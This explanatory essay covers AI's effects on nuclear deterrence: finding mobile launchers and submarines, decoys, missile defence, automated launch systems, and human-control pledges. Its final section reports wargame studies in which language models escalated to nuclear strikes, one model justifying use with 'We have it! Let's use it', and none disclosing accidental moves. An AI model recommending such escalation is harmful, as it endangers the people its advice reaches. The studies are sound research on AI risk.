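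During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Today's attackers have better radar satellites, long-endurance drones and ground sensors. There are also many more satellites in orbit. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that SpaceX alone has more than 8,000, compared with fewer than 500 government satellites in the 1990s. Most of SpaceX's satellites are for communications rather than imaging, but they show how cheap it has become to put sensors into space.

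Those sensors produce far more data than people can examine, but software can examine much of it. Even a low error rate matters, because launchers are so rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 large trucks, and a program recognises 95 percent of the launchers but mislabels 1 percent of the other trucks as launchers. It would report 95 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones. If a better program mislabelled only 0.1 percent of the other trucks, about half of its reported targets would still be ordinary trucks.

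The launcher also keeps moving while the attacker decides what to do and while the missile is in the air. At 40 kilometres an hour, with 20 minutes for the decision and 15 for the flight, it could be anywhere within 23 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 60 to cover that area. If AI cut the decision to 90 seconds, the flight would still take 15 minutes, but the area would shrink to about 380 square kilometres and the attacker would need at least 13 warheads. Knowing which roads the launcher could take would reduce the area and the number of warheads in either case.

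An American nuclear missile can't simply follow a truck-mounted launcher as it moves. Press explains that the United States generally avoids making its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals, because an enemy could jam those signals or use them to corrupt the weapon. Drones can follow a moving launcher, but they would have to survive for hours over defended territory and arrive over every launcher at about the same time.

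### Hunting a submarine

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Machine learning can pick out fainter engine noise from the sounds of waves, whales and cargo ships, but it can't recover a sound that has faded away before reaching a sensor.

The search area grows quickly once trackers lose contact with a submarine. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of open sea after one day. Covering that area would take about 2,300 underwater drones if each could detect the submarine from 5 kilometres away. After five days the area would be 25 times as large.

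An attacker can avoid this search by waiting outside the submarine's home port, or in a strait it must pass through, and following it. The United States did this in the Cold War. Press writes that US forces were at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that Soviet leaders often did not know how exposed their fleet was. Analysts outside government widely believed at the time that such submarines were essentially invulnerable. AI could make trailing cheaper by letting many small drones do the work of a crewed submarine, but drones have limited batteries and struggle to keep up with a submarine that speeds away.

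The danger differs between fleets. In *Correspondence* (Snyder et al., 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. China has only six operational missile submarines, and a Chinese expert cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* rates them below those of other nuclear powers. An improvement in undersea sensors that barely affected the American fleet could therefore threaten most of China's.

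### Counting the survivors

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, 5 survive on average, and the probability that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If the chance per launcher is 99 percent, the probability that none survives is about 37 percent. Even 95 percent is hard to reach. If destroying a launcher takes five steps, each step must succeed about 99 percent of the time (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95). If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, 41 of the 100 launchers survive on average.

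These figures assume that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of the others, which is unlikely if one AI system tracks them all. The defender might cut the system's data links or use camouflage that is new to it. Suppose the attacker normally has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a 10 percent chance of a shared tracking failure that lowers this to 50 percent for every launcher.

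| Assumption | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that 40 or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% against each, independent | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% against each, independent | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99% against each, with a 10% chance of a shared failure | 5.9 | 33% | About 10% |

With the shared failure, the average number of survivors is a poor guide for both sides. It is slightly higher than in the first row, yet the attacker is more than fifty times as likely to destroy the whole force. The attacker also faces a one in ten chance of provoking a nuclear war with a rival that still has about half its force. No test could measure that chance well, because the rival would not reveal its wartime deception beforehand.

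Shared failures can also hurt the defender. If an enemy learned to read the signals a state sends to its launchers, all of them could become easy to find at once. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough could turn the safest weapons into the most exposed ones without any visible sign.

### AI for the side that hides

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is the fullest reply to the idea that better sensors and AI will expose everything. Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), sets out two reasons for Geist's doubts.

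Data can be wrong, and an enemy can falsify it. An analyst who receives conflicting reports needs a basis for deciding which to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality don't provide one.

The other reason is that fitting all the sensor data together can become harder faster than computers improve, even though each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield. For example, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 sightings from one satellite pass with 20 from the next. Programs can find the best pairing for two passes quickly, but with three or more, no known method is fast in every case. Lin points out that the hardest cases may seldom arise and that an approximate answer is often good enough. These points weaken Geist's argument less for a disarming strike than for ordinary battles, because a disarming strike leaves almost no room for approximation and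 the opponent is trying to create the hardest case.

Geist's argument about deception seems stronger. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender also has the advantage of knowing its own weapons. It can build a copy of the attacker's likely detection program and try different disguises until one works, and the attacker may not learn about the disguise until the war.

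Suppose the defender adds 900 decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker's AI classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. The attacker would aim at 90 real launchers and 90 decoys, and would dismiss the other 10 launchers as decoys. Those 10 would survive even if every weapon hit its target.

Press replies that machine learning is good at detecting subtle patterns and will improve as it trains on more data about launchers and submarines. Geist has the better case on whether a complete disarming strike is feasible today, because a few convincing decoys can defeat an otherwise excellent sensor network. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, noting that an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air at the same moment, with no margin for error, while rivals keep changing their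 defences.

Deception does less to reassure a nervous government. Press observes that even sceptics accept that AI will make the people who run nuclear forces less confident that their weapons would survive an attack. Those people cannot inspect the other side's software, so they cannot know whether their decoys fool it.

### If AI speeds up weapons research

AI could also matter by helping engineers design weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly cost and time. Pimpale imagines a scenario in the mid-2030s in which either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI and uses AI to automate most of the research and engineering behind satellites, guidance systems and interceptors. Pimpale estimates that the leader could develop a usable first-strike capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient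 lead.

The most feasible version in the essay is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons, most submarines are in port, and the attacker knows where both are. Only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

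Pimpale examines whether such an attack would be technically possible, not whether any government would order it. Technical feasibility depends on the leading state improving its weapons faster than the victim can respond, and some responses are cheap. A state that sees its rival deploying many sensors and interceptors overhead can send more launchers out of garrison, keep more submarines at sea and dig tunnels. The essay suggests that the attacker might disguise its satellites, but the attacker would have to keep the secret through years of construction.

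The time needed for building and testing also limits how much faster research can speed up a weapons programme. If design takes half of a programme's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole programme still takes 55 percent as long as before. Pimpale accepts this limit. The essay explains well what a disarming strike would require, but everything else in it depends on a projected fall in costs, which is a guess.

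### Missile defence and the last few missiles

Missile defence could turn an incomplete first strike into a successful one, because a system that 500 missiles would overwhelm might stop the five that survived the strike.

The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If five missiles with one warhead each survived, the United States could fire eight interceptors at every warhead. The chance that all eight would miss is 0.45^8, or about 0.2 percent, so the defence would stop all five warheads about 99 percent of the time. If each missile also released seven decoys that radar couldn't distinguish from the warhead, the 44 interceptors would face 40 objects, or roughly one interceptor per object, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would fall to about 5 percent.

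Telling warheads from decoys therefore matters more than adding a few interceptors, and AI might help. Radars are also improving. According to press reports, new semiconductors have made the US Navy's latest missile-defence radar 35 times as sensitive. A radar's range grows with the fourth root of its sensitivity, so this one can detect the same object about 2.4 times as far away.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would go much further. American homeland defence had been designed mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, but Trump's order covers attacks by China and Russia too and calls for interceptors in orbit. These would hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they could release decoys.

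That is expensive because interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away to reach a missile before its engines burn out. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimated that countering ten solid-fuel missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. At that ratio, the 100,000 that Pimpale imagines could handle about 60 missiles. Such a system could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but it might well stop the missiles that survived an American first strike. Beijing therefore has good reason to fear Golden Dome, even if Washington describes it as purely defensive.

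### What Chinese researchers write

Chinese military researchers think American AI could help find, track and strike their country's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is the main finding of a review by Chris Buckley, published in *The New York Times* on 23 November 2026. Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials.

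Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing described a hypothetical scenario in which AI and other technologies cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the change would come before the launch order, in the information that reaches decision-makers. A 90-second decision would make a mobile launcher easier to hit because the launcher would have less time to move, leaving a smaller area to search, but hitting it still would not be easy.

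According to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that China fears a rapid American strike whenever a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. If Chinese commanders believe this, they would have to choose in a crisis between dispersing the launchers, which might expose them, and leaving them in garrison as fixed targets. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China has to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken its retaliation. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) finds that other Chinese analysts write about the same combination and worry about conventional as well as nuclear strikes.

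Chinese experts also disagree. The Jamestown Foundation cites a commentary in the military's newspaper warning that drone swarms could get through air defences and attack nuclear forces before those forces could retaliate. Others reply that drones with conventional explosives can't break open a hardened silo and lack the range of a ballistic missile. They add that launchers can shelter in mountain caves and that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the oceans. Western sceptics describe many of the same physical limits.

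The *Times* review is good evidence that the worry is widespread among Chinese specialists, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since military researchers may have professional reasons to stress new threats. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the *Times* article quotes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. It also reports the *Times*'s judgment that the fear could make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

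China's behaviour is consistent with that fear, but also with simply wanting a larger and more capable force. China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch many from silos at short notice. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, told senators that China's move towards launch on warning creates "a hair trigger kind of environment", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025).

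Press thinks a state can protect its arsenal without launch on warning by combining hardened silos, mobile missiles and other delivery systems, so that no single breakthrough threatens them all. China is already building such a mix.

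## Automated nuclear launch and the pledges to keep humans in control

A government that fears a disarming strike can hand part of the launch decision to a machine to try to ensure that its missiles will fire even if its leaders die first. It might also automate a launch for a more aggressive purpose, making a threat believable by giving up the ability to back down. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, but these promises rule out less than they seem to.

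### Retaliation without leaders

An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying every missile by killing the few people who can order a launch, or by cutting their links to the forces. Strategists call this decapitation. Submarines alone don't solve the problem, because their crews still need an order. Britain addresses it without automation by having each prime minister write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

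In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated response based on AI, because newer weapons leave a president too little time to react. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College attacked the idea, largely because it could cause an accidental launch, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

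The Soviet Union built a partly automatic nuclear launch system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The crew there could fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

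People therefore still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to fire the command rockets. The system determined only when authority passed to the bunker. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a single official in the bunker, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes three officers. It is unclear how much freedom the crew had to refuse. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't confirm this or tell how much the system has changed.

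Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Soviet veterans told Nicholas Thompson, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), that a leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. Without it, a leader might have felt pressure to fire at once. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack. The system also relied partly on a loss of communications as a sign of nuclear attack, and conventional strikes can cut communications too.

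### A threat that its maker cannot withdraw

Perimeter's purpose was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a state could use similar technology to protect a conquest. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out the window will win, provided the other driver sees it in time. Automated launch could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless it is programmed to.

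Suppose an alliance values holding its ground at 20 and would lose 100 in a nuclear strike. It should give way if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20 percent. It will therefore stand firm if it thinks an enemy leader is only 5 percent likely to carry out a nuclear threat, but give way if it thinks a computer is 95 percent likely to do so.

The enemy could get the same result by bluffing. If b is the probability the alliance assigns to the computer really being in charge, then

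chance of a strike = 0.95 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

This exceeds 20 percent when b is above about 17 percent. A leader who can convince the alliance that the chance of the system being on is above about 17 percent gains the benefit of automation and can still back down.

The alliance has good reason to doubt any such claim because bluffing is so attractive, but the worst case is that it mistakes a true claim for a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make the claim more convincing by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly, where backing down would be embarrassing, or sending private messages. A leader might also stay deliberately vague. None of these would prove much, since a leader can switch a system off after a successful demonstration.

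### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to an automated threat. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), explains that people might not have believed a threat of massive attack.

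In one version of the threat, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. The experiment therefore tested a threat that participants had strong reason to believe.

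The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. For the last two surveys, they removed the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public read one version, but each MP read both, in random order, because so few MPs were available.

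| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Up 12 points | Up | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

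Automation changed most answers little. In the 2023 survey, between 42 and 47 percent of the public supported crossing the line whichever version they read, although strong opposition rose from 11 to 20 percent. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Among the MPs, a nine-point fall is a net change of about 10 people out of 117.

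That fall is also statistically fragile. If automation had no effect, a fall that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The researchers tested three outcomes on the MPs, and a common correction for this sets the significance threshold at 1.7 percent, which the result narrowly misses.

Oddly, the MPs became less willing to cross the line even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved. But uncertainty alone would not change the expected damage. A 39 percent risk is as bad on average as an even chance that the risk is either 19 or 59 percent, so this explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself. Another suggestion is that the MPs thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an automated system.

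The 39 percent figure suggests that many MPs doubted the machine would fire, even though they had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was on. Doubts would probably be greater in a real crisis. If people thought there was only a one in four chance that the system was on, the 12-point effect in the first survey would shrink to about 3 points.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could make some people more willing to give way. It is much weaker evidence of what a British cabinet would do, or of whether a Russian leader would think the advantage worth the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' unchanged beliefs that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

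The risk to Russia would be considerable, because the hypothetical system would launch on far less evidence than Perimeter required. Signs of conventional missiles or aircraft would be enough, even without a nuclear explosion or a loss of contact with Russia's leaders. If its sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, a month of operation would carry about a 3 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that NATO had done nothing to trigger.

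### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that this was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of Chinese reluctance to hold nuclear arms talks. A month earlier, the Biden administration had issued a memorandum prohibiting the use of AI to get around existing nuclear launch procedures.

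France and Britain have made a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the promise to intelligence and warning, while Biden and Xi's wording covers only the decision itself. Schwartz and Horowitz find some level of public commitment from the United States, China, Britain and France, but none from Russia.

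On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding.

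According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported it:

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Against | United States, Britain, France | The text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command |
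| Against | Russia | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Against | Israel, North Korea | No published reason in the accounts cited here |
| Abstained | China | Similar to the American, British and French objection |
| Abstained | Pakistan | The text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences between states' practices |
| Abstained | India | No published reason in the accounts cited here |

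*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports these objections. They show that a country could vote against the resolution without opposing human control. Britain and France, for example, opposed a text that cited their own promise. The United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats criticised a related resolution as a step towards centralised global control of the technology.

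States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. At a meeting in December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned against AI in nuclear command systems, according to ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### The Shenzhen talks

A broader agreement looked possible in November 2026. About a week before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the *South China Morning Post* reported that their governments were negotiating controls on AI in the nuclear sphere. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) adds that negotiators had dropped North Korea's nuclear disarmament and Ukraine from the possible topics. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying the talks focused on areas where agreement was possible, particularly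 AI in nuclear command and control. Officials also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a statement against nuclear war but announced no agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI. Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and limits on international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and that states must never fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

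Some accounts of the meeting report pledges or proposals that are not in the declaration the leaders signed. Gulf News' *No winners in nuclear war* states that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

The reports beforehand may have been wrong, the negotiators may have failed to agree, or the governments may have left AI for the later dialogue. Something similar happened in November 2023, when the same newspaper, again citing unnamed sources, reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Instead, they agreed to talks on AI risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Biden and Xi made their statement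 on human control a year later, so the dialogue promised in Shenzhen could still produce one that includes Russia.

### What human control rules out

No government has said exactly what it means by human control. The table gives one reading of two of the promises.

| Arrangement | Biden and Xi: control over the decision | France and Britain: control over informing and executing it |
|---|---|---|
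| A computer fires on sensor data and nobody can intervene | Excluded | Excluded |
| A leader switches on a system that later fires by itself | Unclear, because the leader could call switching it on the decision | Excluded, because no person carries out the launch |
| A system like Perimeter passes authority to an officer, who fires | Allowed | Unclear, because the officer may know only what the machine reports |
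| A president approves an AI-written assessment within minutes | Allowed | Unclear, because nobody has defined "involvement" |

The promises therefore rule out a computer that launches nuclear weapons with no human role, a system no state is known to have. They still have some value, because a government that has promised to keep people in control would find it harder to make an automated threat like the one in the Estonia scenario, or to bluff about having such a system.

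The pledges offer much less protection against a president approving a mistaken assessment. A president who has five minutes to decide and reads 250 words a minute could finish about 1,250 words, with no time left to question them. Automation bias would also make a confident assessment harder to reject, even though the president would still be making the decision.

The Soviet Union had this problem without modern AI. *Out of the Loop Again* describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Although people still controlled the weapons, the program's biased results influenced their fears and contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

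A stricter test would measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, for example by inserting false assessments into a military exercise and counting how many the participants reject. If participants rejected only 5 percent, the human check would remove almost none of the danger. Officials who reject many warnings might also reject a real one, but that mistake does less harm when a state's weapons can survive an attack.

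### Why software is hard to verify

Even a precise promise would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

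No equivalent measurement can show what an AI system will do in a crisis. Researchers can examine a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the available methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later use it to check that the file has not changed. They would still not know whether the missile force was running that file.

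The need to verify a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch depends on why a state might break it. A state that automates launch to frighten an opponent has to announce the system, which reveals the violation. Verification is more necessary when a state automates launch as insurance against a strike that kills its leaders, because it can keep that system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

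### Firebreaks

Because software is so hard to check, some proposals focus on its connections to other systems. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, and proposes technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, a weak source, suggests several designs. Engineers could physically separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence could reach command centres through a "data diode", which lets data travel in only one direction, and a launch could require two people to turn mechanical keys.

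These measures could stop an AI program from sending a launch order, whether because of a fault, a cyberattack or its own planning. A false assessment would still reach the command centre, because the diode allows data to travel in that direction, and the people there would turn the keys themselves if they believed it.

Physical firebreaks should be easier to inspect than software, since an engineer can see whether a cable connects two machines. But inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret sites, and finding no cable in one room would not rule out a connection elsewhere. For now, states are more likely to adopt firebreaks for their own safety than to prove to a rival that they work.

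Kimball also wants a binding commitment to human control, regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, cited in aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue*, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Sun proposes that China and the United States agree on specific red lines and detailed ways of assessing risk, and bring Russia, Britain and France into their existing understanding.

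Kimball's most useful proposal may be that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The proposal doesn't involve AI, but it would give a president much longer to question an AI system's assessment.

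## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A president with more time to question an AI system's assessment would still need to know what such systems tend to recommend. Since 2024 researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. In these studies, a model's "choice" is the option it writes down and its "reasoning" is the text it produces with it, neither of which shows that the model wants anything.

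### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in a simulated wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One model at a time played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and each day the countries picked from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reran part of the game. GPT-4-Base escalated most. Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, quotes one of its explanations: "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred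 kind more likely.

Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in a game without nuclear options. The models' answers overlapped a good deal with the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted when the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that these models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

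### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) drew the most attention of these studies. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional superpowers. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

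In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other until the next turn. The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

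After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game outright. In scenarios with a deadline, the side with more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and in the examples Payne gives, the opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate.

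The table shows how often each model reached each nuclear threshold, as a percentage of the 14 sides it played. A model's game against itself counts as two sides.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

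Tactical use here means a nuclear strike on a military target. A strategic threat means aiming at major cities and demanding surrender.

Only one of the three full nuclear wars in the last column was a deliberate choice. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt stated that the enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's. The model had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to full nuclear war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could make an action more severe but never less, and that Payne's totals count the results as if the models had chosen them.

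Claude never chose full nuclear war, but luck also helped it avoid one. Payne reports that Claude reached the strategic-threat level, two steps below full nuclear war, ten times. If each of those moves had a 10 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one, two or three more steps, each equally likely, there was about an even chance that at least one would have led to full nuclear war.

### What the 95 percent figure means

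Many news reports, including Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games*, said that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling in its title and for tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

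In 20 of the paper's 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side reached tactical nuclear use or higher, also in 20 games. The exception to the second count was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

The headline relies on the second count, which overstates nuclear use. Two steps on the menu are only threats, but they count as crossing the tactical-strike threshold because they rank above it. The count also includes accidents.

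The paper doesn't report how many games included a deliberate nuclear strike, but its details imply that roughly 17 of the 21 games (81 percent), at least, included a strike that was deliberate or may have been accidental. Payne reports that only three strategic threats came before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold. The lower limit assumes that those three threats came in different games and that nobody in those games later fired a nuclear weapon.

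Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. The two sides together made about 31 moves in an average game, and a game was counted if even one of them involved nuclear use. A 9 percent chance of nuclear use per move would produce a figure of 95 percent (1 − 0.91^31 ≈ 0.95). According to the forum post, the paper's chart shows that no model reached tactical use or higher in more than 11 percent of its moves.

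In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly describes the accidents as the models choosing to go beyond what their own reasoning called for. A random rule had changed their moves.

### Deadlines and unused concessions

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
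| Median of the highest score reached | 175 | 900 |
| Sides reaching tactical use or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and a score of 900 falls between the two strategic threats. In one game over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited strike and won. Claude's highest moves, by contrast, were about the same with or without a deadline.

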